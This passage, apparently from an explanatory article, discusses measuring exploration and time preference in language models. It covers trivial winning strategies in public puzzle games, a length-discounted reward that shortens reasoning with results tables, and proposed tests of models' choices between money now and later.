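A high score can also have little to do with exploration. Liew, an independent researcher, examined the 25 public games and found that trivial strategies could win all of them. Ten needed only one blind action, and eight needed one action repeated 50 to 200 times. The foundation's verified scores come from games that are not public, so this criticism doesn't apply to them directly.

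Liew also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on five of the public games with different numbers of exploratory actions. The results show how hard it is to measure the value of exploration on so few games:

| Exploratory actions allowed | Games won out of five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 |

The first row has a zero because the program is designed not to act until it has formed a hypothesis. A larger version of the model won one game without exploring. No row has more than two wins, so the other differences could be due to chance.

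Liew found that the small model didn't try selecting a cell in four further games, although that action was available and would have won them at once. Liew suggests that its training text had made directional moves seem more likely. If so, the model neglected the action because of its training, not because it had calculated the possible loss from trying it. A record of which actions a model takes can't distinguish these explanations.

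### Training a model to finish sooner

The method that Ayoub and colleagues used to shorten language models' reasoning shows how many decisions the designers have to make. If the model writes $K$ tokens of reasoning, its reward is

$$R=\gamma^{K}r_{\text{correct}}+r_{\text{format}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards the correct layout. Only the reward for correctness shrinks with length, and only reasoning tokens count towards it. When the designers discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from the end of long numbers.

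The formula favours shorter answers only when they are correct. A wrong answer gets no reward for correctness, whatever its length, so the model gains nothing by giving up quickly on a hard problem. A fixed penalty per token would also apply to wrong answers, so it could encourage the model to give up early.

The designers set γ as low as they could without reducing accuracy in training. They also penalised large changes to the model between updates, because a model under strong pressure to be brief can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

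| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Average tokens without | Average tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

In these tests, the answers became 22 to 37 per cent shorter and accuracy mostly stayed about the same. Accuracy was stable on the first two tests partly because the designers rejected values of γ that lowered it in training. The Phi-4 results are more independent because the model trained on a different collection of problems, though that collection included AMC problems from before 2023.

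Here γ reflects a real constraint, since each token takes computing time. But γ was a training setting, and the finished model doesn't use it when answering a question. Discounting during training made the model's answers short, so their length doesn't show that the model prefers to finish early.

### Asking a model to choose between now and later

An experimenter can ask a language model whether it would take 100 dollars today or 120 dollars in a month, then vary the amounts and delays. The answers may form a neat discount curve, but it would be hard to say what the curve measures. The model doesn't receive the money or wait for the month. It could also produce a human-looking curve by imitation, because it has learned from text in which people make such choices, give financial advice and describe experiments on discounting.

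One check is to change the character the model plays. If it answers patiently as a pension adviser and impatiently as a gambler, the discount curve describes the characters rather than the model. Another is to change the wording, the currency or the order of the options, which shouldn't affect the answers of an agent with a stable preference. Stable answers still wouldn't prove that the model has such a preference, because they could come from stable patterns in its training text.

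Choices that affect the model's own task would be better evidence. For example, the model could choose between submitting an answer now for a small score and working longer for a larger one. The experimenter could then check whether its patience in the task matched its answers about money. In a similar comparison, monkeys' choices in a delay task poorly predicted when they would leave a food patch.

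An experimenter can also control a language model's training, but not a wild animal's evolution. Ayoub and colleagues trained matching pairs of models, one with discounting and one without, and compared their accuracy and the length of their answers. A simple further test would be to ask both models in a pair to choose between money now and money later. If the discounted model gave more impatient answers, its training on tokens would have affected its choices about money. If the answers were the same, they would more likely come from the text that both models had learned from.
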